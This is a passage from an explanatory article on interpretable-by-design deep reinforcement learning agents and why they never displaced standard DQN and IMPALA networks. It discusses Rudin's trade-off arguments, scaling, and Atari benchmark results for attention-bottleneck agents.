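# Why interpretable-by-design deep reinforcement learning architectures never displaced standard ones

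## Deep reinforcement learning agents and the idea of building them to be readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with very many adjustable weights, to choose the agent's actions. Such agents have learned to play Atari video games and the board game Go at a high level, but their networks output moves without explanations. Between about 2016 and 2022, several research groups tried to change this by building agents that are interpretable by design, meaning that the agent's own computation passes through parts a person should be able to read. Some of these agents scored as well as the ordinary networks their designers compared them with, but most people who build agents kept using ordinary networks.

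### How an agent learns to play Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Every brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. If the ball gets past the paddle, the player loses a life.

In Breakout, a reinforcement learning agent's observation is the picture on the screen. The agent can do nothing, release the ball, or move left or right, and its reward at each step is the change in score. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, and the agent's task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole game. Most useful moves earn nothing immediately, because the brick breaks a second or two later. The agent therefore needs to estimate the reward still to come, and a value function provides that estimate.

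*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the best-known way to learn such an estimate from the screen. Its agent, developed at Google DeepMind, was called a deep Q-network, or DQN. The "Q" stands for the action value Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by 0.99. The DQN agent chose an action on every fourth frame of a 60-frame-per-second game, or fifteen times a second, so a brick that falls 100 decisions from now (just under seven seconds) counts about 0.37 times as much as one that falls at once. Once the Q-values are accurate, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest one.

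Training starts from random weights and random button presses. After each move, the learning algorithm compares the network's prediction with what happened. Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 17.0, the agent moves left, a brick falls, and the estimate for the best action in the next situation is 16.6. The reward plus the discounted new estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 16.6, or about 17.4, so the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the original estimate. Nobody labels moves as good or bad. Mnih and colleagues reduced the share of random moves from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and trained on each game for 50 million frames, around 38 days of play. To keep learning stable, they drew training examples at random from a store of the most recent million frames.

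The network's predicted values can make sense to a human player. In a stretch of Breakout plotted by Mnih and colleagues, the predicted value was about 17 while the agent cleared the lowest bricks. It rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through to the top of the wall, and went above 23 once the ball was through and could bounce around there, clearing bricks by itself. A viewer can tell from these values that the network predicts a large gain in reward, but not which features of the picture led to that prediction. Finding those features requires looking at how the network is built.

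### The standard architecture

DQN first shrinks each screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacks the four most recent ones, so that the input contains some information about motion. The stack then passes through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. The first layer applies 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels to the stacked screens. The second applies 64 filters of 4 × 4 to the first layer's output, and the third applies 64 filters of 3 × 3 to the second layer's output, which produces 3,136 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every unit, turns these into 512 numbers, and a last layer turns those into one Q-value per action.

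*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network has 1,693,362 adjustable weights for a game with 18 actions. About 95% of them are in the single fully connected layer of 512 units. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the approach as end-to-end because the agent learns joystick actions directly from raw pixels, without hand-designed features such as a ball detector.

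Three years later, a second DeepMind team published a deeper network that also became a common choice. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) is mainly about training one agent on experience from many machines at once. Its larger network has 15 convolutional layers and 1.6 million weights, slightly fewer weights than DQN. According to *Impoola* (2025), the network has three stages with 16, 32 and 32 channels, followed by a layer of 256 units. Each stage has one convolution, a pooling step that shrinks the image, and two residual blocks. A residual block adds its input back to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The IMPALA agent outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a single value for the current situation.

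Designers can also place an LSTM (long short-term memory) after the convolutions. This recurrent layer carries information from each step to the next, so the agent can use events that have left the screen. Espeholt and colleagues call a convolutional network followed by an LSTM and an output layer "a typical deep RL agent", although they left the LSTM out for their Atari experiments.

Anyone with the file for one of these networks can print every weight and every intermediate number, but making sense of them is difficult. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes two properties that help explain why. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and the weights in reasonable time. A person couldn't do this for DQN, which needs more than nine million multiplications for each decision and makes fifteen decisions a second. A model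 is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. DQN's 512 units have no assigned meaning, since training shaped them only to predict reward. The position of the ball may be spread over a hundred of them, and any one of them may respond to the ball, the paddle and a missing brick together.

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) make the same complaint about the standard design in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. They write that it works very well, but that it is hard to tell how the agent decides, what information it uses and why it makes mistakes. Lipton cautions that the size of any alternative matters as much as its form, since an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

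### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

One response is post hoc explanation, which leaves the network unchanged and uses a separate method to explain it after training. The DQN paper already contained an example. It plotted the 512 numbers for many moments of the game Space Invaders in two dimensions, so that moments the network represents similarly appear close together. Some neighbouring moments looked similar on screen, while others looked quite different but had similar expected rewards.

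A more common tool is the saliency map, a picture of which regions of the input affect the output. Researchers usually make one by altering parts of the screen and recording how much the agent's choice changes. Mott and colleagues note that such a map cannot show when a decision depends on something being absent from the frame. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects more broadly that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not explain how the network uses it. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces nearly the same evidence map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

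Rudin's remedy is to build models that are interpretable in the first place. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction for agents. He separates policies that are understandable by their form, such as a set of rules or an equation, from surrogates, which are simpler models trained to imitate an opaque agent. Training a surrogate is known as distillation, and it blurs the boundary because the surrogate can also replace the agent. An engineer who distils a Breakout network into a short program can let the program play, in which case its code controls the paddle. If the network keeps playing and the program is used only to explain it, the explanation is post hoc, however readable the program is.

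Fidelity is different from faithfulness. Fidelity is how often an imitating model chooses the same action as the model it imitates. *ReShap* (2026), a method that explains agents through simpler surrogates, computes it as a percentage of situations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

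High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose a Breakout network uses the last few frames to work out where the ball will land, and a one-line rule imitates it by chasing the ball's current position. The two would agree on most frames, but the rule would misdescribe how the network plays. It would fail most visibly when the ball is about to rebound off a side wall. Rudin gives the more serious example of models that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Both factors are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so an imitating model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race alone, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the original used race. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement about which parts of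 the input mattered.

The literature does not consistently distinguish the terms. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats them under one heading and uses "fidelity score" for a different test, in which researchers remove the pixels or moments that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent plays. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this a test of faithfulness.

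Rudin holds that models that are interpretable by design supply their own explanations, and that these are faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that these models should face the same tests as post hoc methods. Whether Rudin's argument holds depends largely on the design. It holds almost by definition for a short list of rules over named quantities, because the rules are the computation, but not for an agent with one readable stage between two ordinary networks, because those networks are still opaque. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that no method will ever meet a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead.

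### Four families of readable agents

The attempts to build readable agents fall into four families, given here in the order in which they appeared.

In an agent with an attention bottleneck, the network gives every region of the screen a weight, compresses the regions into a weighted sum and chooses an action from that sum. The weights form a map that a person can lay over the picture. Sorokin and colleagues added attention to DQN in December 2015, mainly to improve it, with interpretability as a side benefit. Mott and colleagues made interpretability the main purpose in 2019.

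Symbolic hybrids use a neural network to turn the screen into symbols, such as objects and their positions, and then choose actions by operating on those symbols. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* proposed this combination in September 2016, and agents controlled by short, readable programs followed from 2018.

Key-value memories replace the last layers of the network with a small table. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018), each action has a fixed number of stored keys, each with a constant value. The agent computes an action's Q-value by weighting these values by how closely the current situation matches each key.

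Prototype agents compare the current situation with stored examples, or with learned vectors tied to those examples, so their explanations take the form "this looks like that". *ProtoX* (2022) brought the idea to reinforcement learning, but it learns by imitating an already trained black-box agent, so it is partly a post hoc method.

### What displacement would have meant

A new architecture can displace an old one in several places, and success in one does not bring success in the others.

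People who have no strong view about architecture get whatever their software library uses by default. For images, the library Stable-Baselines3 defaults to the "Nature CNN", the convolutional design from the 2015 DQN paper published in *Nature*, according to its documentation page *Policy Networks*. For simple lists of numbers, it defaults to two fully connected layers. RLlib, another library, also offers convolutional and fully connected networks, with optional recurrent and attention layers.

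Old network designs have also lasted in research papers, where authors tend to compare a new method against a baseline network that their reviewers already know. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) notes that even current state-of-the-art algorithms use the 2015 encoder, and *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) describes the IMPALA network as widely used in research on agents that learn from images. The Atari agents in *PolicyGuard* (2026) use DQN's three convolutional layers, with the same filter sizes, and add a recurrent layer on top.

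The last criterion is whether leading systems, those that set records or do practical work, use the architecture. A readable architecture could have met this criterion without becoming a library default, for instance if the builders of a few important systems had needed to inspect them. It could also have failed every criterion and still kept a lasting niche, but that would not count as displacement.

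Attention complicates the verdict because it did become standard, though without the narrow bottleneck that was supposed to make it readable. It is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and many later agents use it as well. In the common form, self-attention, every position in the image attends to every other position and the spatial layout survives, as Mott and colleagues explain. In their agent, the queries come from the recurrent layer at the top, and the answer to each query is one short vector, summed over the whole screen. Any information the agent gets about the current frame has to pass through that sum, in the proportions that the attention map shows. A transformer stacks many layers of attention and also carries information past each of them through residual connections, so no single map accounts for everything the model took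 from its input.

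## What theory predicts about the cost of a transparent design

One theoretical argument that readability must reduce performance is that it restricts the choice of policies. Only some of the Breakout policies that a large network could represent would also fit into a ten-line program. The best of these also belongs to the larger set, so its average reward cannot exceed that of the best policy there. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) accordingly calls the trade-off "inevitable" for decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that become harder to read as they grow.

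The inequality doesn't specify the size of the gap, which can be zero. It also applies only when one class contains the other. An agent with an added attention mechanism has parts that DQN lacks, so neither network is a restricted version of the other. The inequality also compares the best policies that exist, but an engineer has to use the policy that training produces.

### Three sources of error

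Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the shortfall of a trained model into three parts. They had prediction from examples in mind, but the split carries over to agents. Let π* be the best possible policy, π_F the best one in the chosen class F, π_n the one in F that does best on the experience collected so far, and π̂ the one that training actually returns. Then:

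J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π_F)] + [J(π_F) − J(π_n)] + [J(π_n) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from leaving good policies out of the class. The second is the estimation error, which arises because limited experience can make the wrong policy look best. The third is the optimisation error, which comes from training that stops short of the best policy it could have found.

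A restriction cannot lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, so the sum of the two may rise or fall. Suppose perfect play in some game earns 400 points. A large network could represent perfect play, but it loses 60 points to estimation error and 20 to optimisation error, and scores 320. The best policy a restricted design can represent earns 380, so the design loses 20 points to approximation error. If it loses only 10 more to estimation error and 20 to optimisation error, it scores 350, which is 30 points more than the large network.

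The estimation error falls because a small class of models has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data. In Bottou and Bousquet's simplest bound, for models that are linear in their weights, this error grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of examples. A model with a hundredth of the weights therefore needs a hundredth of the examples for the same guarantee. The bound is often pessimistic, as they point out, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

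The split assumes that the agent will meet the same kinds of situations in use as in training. When the situations differ, a restriction may help even more, provided it matches something that stays true in the new setting. For example, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) reported in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that their short programs for driving a simulated racing car performed worse than a neural driver but transferred more easily to tracks absent from training.

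How much this matters depends on whether data or computing time is scarce. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish problems limited by the number of examples from those limited by computing time. An Atari simulator can produce new frames for as long as it runs, so game-playing agents mostly face a compute limit and gain little from a design that saves on examples. A restricted design is more promising for a robot that wears out or a hospital with a fixed set of patient records.

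### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin goes further and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She criticizes a diagram in a 2016 funding call from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that plots the supposed trade-off without units or data. In one of her examples, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted reoffending in data from Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from reading the models, spotting errors in the data and correcting them.

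*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison of seven types of model, all applied to a credit dataset with 23 features to predict who will default on a loan. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, with margins of about two points either way. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%, and a readable model that adds up a handful of sub-scores scored highest.

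Her explanation relies on the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and five colleagues, defines the Rashomon set as all models f in a class whose loss is at most Loss(f*) + ε, where f* is a reference model, usually the best one, and ε is a difference in loss too small to matter in practice.

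The Rashomon set will contain a simple, readable model if it is large enough and every complicated model is similar to a simple one. To make this precise, models can be treated as points in a space, with similar models close together and every complicated model within some distance δ of a simple one. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, the simple model nearest the ball's centre is also in the set, so it is almost as accurate as the best model. If the set contains ten such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least ten simple models.

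*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to expect large sets of nearly optimal models. Whether a borrower defaults, for example, depends partly on events that no application form records. This randomness makes complicated models overfit, so analysts switch to a simpler class of models, and a relatively large share of the models in that class perform nearly as well as the best one in it.

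### From loan applications to screens and long games

The argument therefore depends on noisy outcomes and a class of simple models that stays close to the class of complicated ones. Rudin made it for tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or debt. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes image recognition and language as non-noisy problems, says neural networks dominate both, and grants that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

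Atari games look more like those problems than like credit scoring. DQN's input is a stack of four screens containing 28,224 pixel values. The ball can be anywhere on the screen, so no pixel has a fixed meaning, and a short rule over six pixels cannot track the ball. A short rule can be a good credit model because inputs such as age and debt mean the same thing for every applicant. Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and suggests prototype layers for images instead. Networks with these layers added have roughly matched the accuracy of the original networks, but the layers beneath the prototypes are still ordinary network layers.

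Breakout also has little noise, since the last few frames almost entirely determine where the ball will land. Rudin and colleagues warn that a Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function fixes every label without randomness. They conclude that approximating a trained model with a simpler one, as distillation does, will generally involve a trade-off, even on a problem where fitting the original noisy data would not. They mention an exception for problems whose categories lie far apart, such as recognising handwritten digits, where almost any method does well. Parts of Breakout may be like this, because several moves are equally good while the ball is high up the screen.

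The argument is also weaker for long sequences of actions. A credit model that loses one percentage point of accuracy misclassifies one more applicant in a hundred, and those errors don't affect later applicants. An agent that makes fifteen decisions a second and gets an extra 1% of them wrong makes an extra mistake about every seven seconds. Each mistake can lead it into situations it never saw in training, where it is likely to make more.

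Rashomon sets exist for sequential tasks. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate an optimal policy for a small simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They constructed every situation each policy could reach and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically, although these networks differed in how strongly they relied on inputs such as fuel and position. The differences mattered when the task changed, and the chance of completing seven jobs ranged from 0 to 100% among five of these policies. All 100 policies were neural networks with ten meaningful inputs, so the experiment is evidence that good policies are plentiful on a small task, but not that any of them is readable.

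In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors reported that no general method for deep reinforcement learning was known to be both interpretable and well-performing. They listed as an open problem when an interpretable policy can perform as well as a standard one. For tabular data, they offered the rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms score alike, an equally good simple model probably exists. They wanted a comparable test for reinforcement learning agents but did not have one.

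### Why rules and programs are hard to train

Even where a good readable policy exists, a learning algorithm still has to find it. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This works because a small change in a weight usually makes a small change in the output.

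A rule's decisions change in jumps as its threshold changes. In the rule "move right if the ball is more than k pixels to the right of the paddle", positions are whole pixels, so raising k from 4.0 to 4.9 changes nothing, and the gradient is zero. Raising it to 5.0 flips every decision in which the distance is exactly five. Changes to a program's structure are worse, because there is no halfway point between having an extra "if" and not having it.

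The difficulty shows up on tiny problems. Kohler and colleagues built five classification tasks, each with 16 data points and two features, that a decision tree only two questions deep could solve perfectly. They had reinforcement learning agents build the tree step by step, with five runs per task, and no type of agent found the best tree consistently. This was partly because the formulation hid information from the agent while it built the tree. Kohler and colleagues then proved that a version without hidden information suffices for classification.

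Verma and colleagues describe the space of possible programs as "vast and nonsmooth". To make the search easier, their method, neurally directed program search, first trains a standard network and then looks for a program that imitates it. An engineer who uses this method still has to train a standard network, and also faces the trade-off that Rudin and colleagues expect when a simple model imitates a complicated one.

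Rudin agrees that readable models are hard to optimise, and regards this as a reason to build better algorithms. For rule lists, she minimises the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules, so with λ = 0.01 each extra rule must remove at least one percentage point of error. Checking every possible list could take impractically long, but her group's algorithm CORELS found the provably best one for the Broward County data in under a minute. CORELS relied on a fixed table of past cases. An agent's designer has no such table, because each new policy reaches different situations and has to play more games before anyone knows how good it is.

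Attention weights and similarities to prototypes vary smoothly, so designs built on them can use gradient descent and avoid most of this problem. They still face a milder one, though. Rudin notes that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary networks because researchers have not yet developed equivalent training tricks for them. This difficulty could shrink if more people worked on it.

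### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, co-author of a leading textbook on reinforcement learning, made a much less hopeful prediction for designs built around human ideas. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually win by a large margin. He writes that building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that the gains later level off and the approach even holds back progress. His examples include chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997 to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding, and Go, which followed the same course 20 years later. He thinks researchers make this mistake because computing power is roughly constant over a single project, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to improve, even though computing becomes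 far cheaper over a slightly longer period.

Sutton says designers should stop building in space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, among other things. Symbolic agents are built on objects and their positions, so if he is right, they should do well in early, small experiments and then fall behind.

The best reply to Sutton draws on his own account of computer vision. He says that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances" instead of hand-designed features. But convolution is also a human idea about space, that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. It survived because networks that use it keep improving with more computing power. On this view, where a structure came from matters less than whether it still helps as computing power grows. Sutton concedes that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says they tend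 to in practice, partly because time spent on one is unavailable for the other.

The lesson therefore counts against some readable designs more than others. A programmer who gives an agent the vocabulary "ball, paddle, brick" has built in a lot of knowledge about Breakout. An attention bottleneck builds in almost none, because training determines where the agent looks, but it limits how much the agent can take in at once. Whether that limit hurts more as agents grow is a question about scaling.

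### A fixed cost and a growing one

Researchers often model the relationship between error and compute as L = aC^(−b), where L is the model's error, C is the compute used in training, a is the error at one unit of compute, and b sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows. Suppose a standard design has a = 10 and b = 0.10. One transparent design always needs twice as much compute to reach the same error, and another has the same a but b = 0.09.

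| Design | Error at C = 1,000 | Error at C = 1 billion | Share of the budget a standard design needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10C^(−0.10) | 5.01 | 1.26 | 100% at both |
| Twice the compute, 10(C/2)^(−0.10) | 5.37 | 1.35 | 50% at both |
| Smaller exponent, 10C^(−0.09) | 5.37 | 1.55 | 50%, then 13% |

At the small budget, the two transparent designs are indistinguishable. At a budget a million times larger, the design with the fixed penalty still wastes half its compute, while the one with the smaller exponent wastes seven-eighths, a share that keeps growing with scale. The latter's error goes from 7% above the standard design's to 23% above. Someone who values readability might accept always needing twice the compute, particularly as computing gets cheaper, but a penalty that grows with scale is much harder to accept for anyone trying to build the most capable system.

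A transparent design can have lower error than the standard one at small budgets and higher error at large ones. With a = 8 and b = 0.08, its error at 1,000 units is 4.60, compared with 5.01 for the standard design. The curves cross at about 70,000 units, and at a billion its error is 1.52, compared with 1.26. This example illustrates Sutton's prediction, and a researcher who tested only at the small budget would have reported that the transparent design was better. Telling the cases apart takes training runs at several widely spaced budgets. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* offers this kind of evidence for its claim that the cost of transparency in the company's model Steerling-8B is fixed.

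## Benchmark results for agents with an attention bottleneck

Three research groups tested agents with an attention bottleneck on video games between 2015 and 2020. Each group tried essentially one size of network, so we can't tell from their scores whether the bottleneck lowers performance more in larger networks. Even at the sizes tested, the bottleneck's effect on performance is hard to isolate from the headline scores, because most of the comparisons changed several things at once.

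### Soft and hard attention in 2015

Sorokin and colleagues started from a version of DQN that replaces the large fully connected layer with an LSTM. Their convolutional layers turn a single frame into a 7 × 7 grid, with 256 numbers describing each cell. A small attention network then weights each cell based on its contents and the LSTM's state from the previous step.

The team tried two ways of using the attention weights. Soft attention takthe weighted sum of all the cells, so the LSTM receives 256 numbers instead of 12,544. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities and picks one cell at random. Hard attention is easier to interpret because everything the LSTM receives comes from one cell, but it is harder to train. Gradients can't pass through a random pick, so the team had to estimate the value of each pick from the rewards that followed. They also initialized the hard agent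 with convolutional weights from a trained soft agent.

The team reported average scores on five Atari games:

| Game | DQN | DQN with an LSTM | Hard attention | Soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 241 | 72 | 20 | 11 |
| Seaquest | 1,284 | 1,421 | 3,005 | 7,263 |
| Space Invaders | 916 | 571 | 558 | 650 |
| Tutankham | 197 | 181 | 128 | 197 |
| Gopher | 1,976 | 3,512 | 2,510 | 5,356 |

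Soft attention, with about half as many weights as DQN, beat it on two games, tied on one and lost on two. The DQN with an LSTM is a closer comparison because it has the same kind of memory, and soft attention beat it on every game except Breakout. Adding the LSTM had already cut DQN's Breakout score from 241 to 72, so attention did not cause the whole drop. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that they had trained the LSTM on sequences that were too short. Lengthening the sequences from four steps to ten improved the Breakout scores, but they stayed below DQN's.

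Hard attention is more readable than soft attention but was harder to train, as theory would predict. It did worse on four of the five games. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen, the hard-attention agent never learned to surface for air.

These were small experiments, with agents trained for five million steps, about a tenth of the training in the 2015 DQN paper. Each score is the best of 100 evaluations during training, which overstates the performance of an agent whose scores vary widely. Sorokin and colleagues presented images as evidence that attention also added "some degree of interpretability". In one example, a bright patch moves from the oxygen gauge to the submarine as the submarine surfaces.

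### How DeepMind's agent reads the screen

The agent that Mott and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2019 became the standard example of an agent with an attention bottleneck. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) still used it as the leading interpretable baseline for its own design.

Its first stage has two convolutional layers and a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent layer whose memory keeps the layout of the picture. This stage turns a colour frame of 210 × 160 pixels into a grid of 27 × 20 cells, with 128 numbers per cell. Eight of these numbers form the cell's key, which determines how much the agent reads from the cell. The other 120 form its value, the content the agent reads.

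The agent later adds the cells together, and because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, the sum alone would lose the information about where things are. To preserve it, Mott and colleagues attach a spatial basis to every key and value, a set of 64 fixed numbers that together work like coordinates. Each number comes from a wave pattern across the grid, such as cos(πui/h) × cos(πvj/w), where i and j are the cell's row and column, h and w are the grid's height and width, and u and v set how fast the wave repeats.

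A second LSTM, at the top of the network, chooses the actions. Its state from the previous step passes through a small network that produces four queries of 72 numbers each, the same length as a key with its coordinates. For each query q, the agent then calculates:

1. a score for every cell, s(i,j) = Σ q_l K(i,j,l), which is high when the key K resembles the query;
2. a weight for every cell, A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s), where the sum runs over all cells, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1 (this step is the softmax);
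3. an answer, a = Σ A(i,j) V(i,j), which is the weighted sum of the values V.

The weights A are the attention map. The LSTM receives the four answers, the queries, and the previous action and reward, and outputs a policy and a value estimate. The queries determine what the agent attends to, and they come from the previous step, before the current frame arrives. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention.

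In a simplified example with a 2 × 2 grid, each key holds three numbers: how much the cell looks like a ball, its horizontal position x (−1 for left, 1 for right) and its vertical position y (−1 for bottom, 1 for top). Each value holds the speed of whatever is in the cell, followed by the same two coordinates. The query (2, 0, 0) matches a ball anywhere on the screen.

| Cell | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
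|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, −1, 1) |
| Top right | (1.5, 1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 | (5, 1, 1) |
| Bottom left | (0.5, −1, −1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | (1, −1, −1) |
| Bottom right | (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (0, 1, −1) |

The exponentials add up to about 24.80, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The speed in the answer is 0.81 × 5 + 0.11 × 1 = 4.16. Both coordinates come to 0.70, so the answer indicates to the LSTM that something fast is near the top right. The query (0, 2, −2) instead selects by position, putting 96% of the weight on the bottom right corner whatever that cell contains.

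If all four weights were 0.25, the answer would be a speed of 1.5 at position (0, 0), and the ball's location would be lost. Spreading attention evenly therefore destroys information, which creates pressure during training for sharper maps. In the full-sized agent, the four answers contain 736 numbers, which summarise 64,800 values plus the coordinates.

### Scores on 57 Atari games

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games and reported human-normalised scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a reference human's score. They compared their attention agent with two agents built on the 15-layer IMPALA network, one feedforward and without memory, the other with an LSTM on top. The attention agent had a median score of 407.1%, against 284.5% for the feedforward agent and 45.0% for the LSTM agent. The mean scores, in the same order, were 1,649.0%, 1,479.5% and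 1,222.0%.

The LSTM baseline is of little use for judging attention. It scored below 10% on 20 of the games, including 0.3% on Alien and 2.0% on Pong, yet it had the best score of the three agents on Chopper Command (8,622%) and James Bond (5,819%). An LSTM can in principle learn to ignore its memory and act like the feedforward network, so scores near zero on games that the feedforward network plays well suggest that the LSTM's training failed.

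That leaves the feedforward network as the serious competitor. The paper's appendix lists every score on every game, and other summaries of the same list give a less favourable picture of attention:

| Measure | Feedforward | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent per game** | | |
| Median | 284.5% | 407.1% |
| Mean | 1,479.5% | 1,649.0% |
| Mean, counting scores above 100% as 100% | 83% | 77% |
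| Games at or above the human score | 44 | 42 |
| Games with the higher score (5 ties) | 26 | 26 |
| **One agent for all games** | | |
| Median | 31.7% | 26.4% |
| Mean, counting scores above 100% as 100% | 42% | 35% |
| Games with the higher score (1 tie) | 34 | 22 |

The headline medians and means seem to leave out one game, since the medians over all 57 rows are 401.1% and 275.0%, but this makes little difference. A few games dominate the ordinary mean, so it is a poor measure of overall performance. The attention agent's lead of 4,066 points on Assault raises its mean by about 71 points relative to the feedforward network, and its deficit of 5,873 points on Chopper Command lowers it by about 103. Capping the scores removes this effect, and the feedforward network then scores slightly higher.

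The two designs did well on different games. Attention scored 1,844% on Berzerk against the feedforward network's 40%, and 1,139% on Amidar against 51%. But it scored only 2.1% on Battle Zone against 152%, and 0.6% on Kangaroo against 179%. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers of Mott and colleagues' paper asked about losses like these. One reasoned that attention should never do worse than a standard network, because the agent could always spread its attention evenly. This is wrong because, as the 2 × 2 example shows, spreading attention evenly averages the screen, whereas a standard network keeps the cells separate. The other asked whether the attention maps gave any clue to the failures on Chopper Command and James Bond. That would have been a good practical test of the maps' usefulness, but the paper doesn't explain these failures.

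Mott and colleagues also trained single agents on all 57 games at once. The feedforward network led on 34 games and the attention agent on 22. The feedforward network also had the higher capped mean, which they used to choose training settings during these runs. One possible reason is that four narrow queries are too few for an agent that must play 57 different games, in which case the bottleneck would hurt performance more as the tasks became more varied. Another possible reason is that the attention agent had only two vision layers, compared with the feedforward network's fifteen, a difference that would matter more when one network has to recognise the objects in every game.

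The single-game results have the same problem. The attention agent differs from the feedforward network in its vision layers and memory as well as its bottleneck, so its gain on Berzerk might come from memory and its loss on Kangaroo from weaker vision. The appendix gives one number per agent and game, with no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. Mott and colleagues chose their training settings by trying alternatives on six games, and they don't describe a separate search for the baselines. They claim only that their agent is "competitive", and the single-game scores support that.

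### Does it matter where the queries come from?

Mott and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on seven games, changing only how the agent computed its attention weights. One variant used learned queries that never changed, and another had no queries and weighted each cell by the size of its key. The median scores were 541.1% for the original agent, 274.7% for fixed queries and 274.5% for no queries.

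The text reports significant drops on six of the seven games, but the appendix scores show them on five. On Enduro, all three agents scored about 275%. On Seaquest, the fixed-query agent scored 1,436% and the original agent scored 28%.

The original agent's 28% on Seaquest is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where the attention agent scored 547% on the same game. Either the training differed in a way the paper does not mention, or two runs of the same design can differ by a factor of almost twenty. If runs ordinarily vary that much, many of the single-game wins and losses could be luck.

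A NeurIPS reviewer separately objected that fixed queries differ from the original agent's queries in two ways, because the original queries both depend on the agent's memory of the game and change over time. The reviewer suggested adding an agent whose attention map changes on a learned schedule without using its memory. This would show whether the gain comes from using memory to choose relevant queries or simply from attending to different places at different times.

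### Ten patches and 3,667 weights

In DeepMind's agent, convolutional layers process the whole screen before attention selects from it. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, put the attention bottleneck first. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this approach as selecting from raw patches before any encoding layer.

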